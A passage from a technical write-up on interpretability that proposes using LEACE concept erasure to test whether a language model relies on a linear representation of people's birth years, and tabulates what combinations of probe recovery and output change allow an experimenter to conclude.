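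A deletion test for birth years would be feasible with existing methods. One could fit LEACE on the names of many thousands of people, apply it to the name tokens in one layer after another, and check on new people that a refitted probe has an R² near 0. If the model relies on the linear representation, its answers should lose most of their correlation with the true years, while deleting random directions should have little effect. Asking about the same people's professions would show whether the edit had also damaged the model's recall of other facts about them.

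### What each outcome permits

An experimenter can combine the refit check with the change in output, as long as random deletions of the same size are the baseline for deciding whether the output changed. Partial recovery, as in most of Jiang's pretrained runs, falls between the rows.

| Refitted probe | Output | What one may conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Unchanged | The model can do without this direction at this layer and token. It may still use the quantity. | Parity in Mamba-130M, one direction deleted |
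| Recovers | Changed | The model is sensitive to the deletion. This doesn't show that it needs the quantity, which is still there. | Nesting depth in the four-layer transformer, one direction deleted |
| Fails | Unchanged | For this task, the model doesn't need the quantity in linear form at this layer and token. It may use a nonlinear form, restore the quantity later or get it by another route. | Phrase boundaries in BERT, with the word visible |
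| Fails | Changed | The model needs something in the deleted directions. It may be the quantity, a correlated attribute or unrelated information that the deletion also removed. | Parity in the four-layer Mamba-2, 66 directions deleted |
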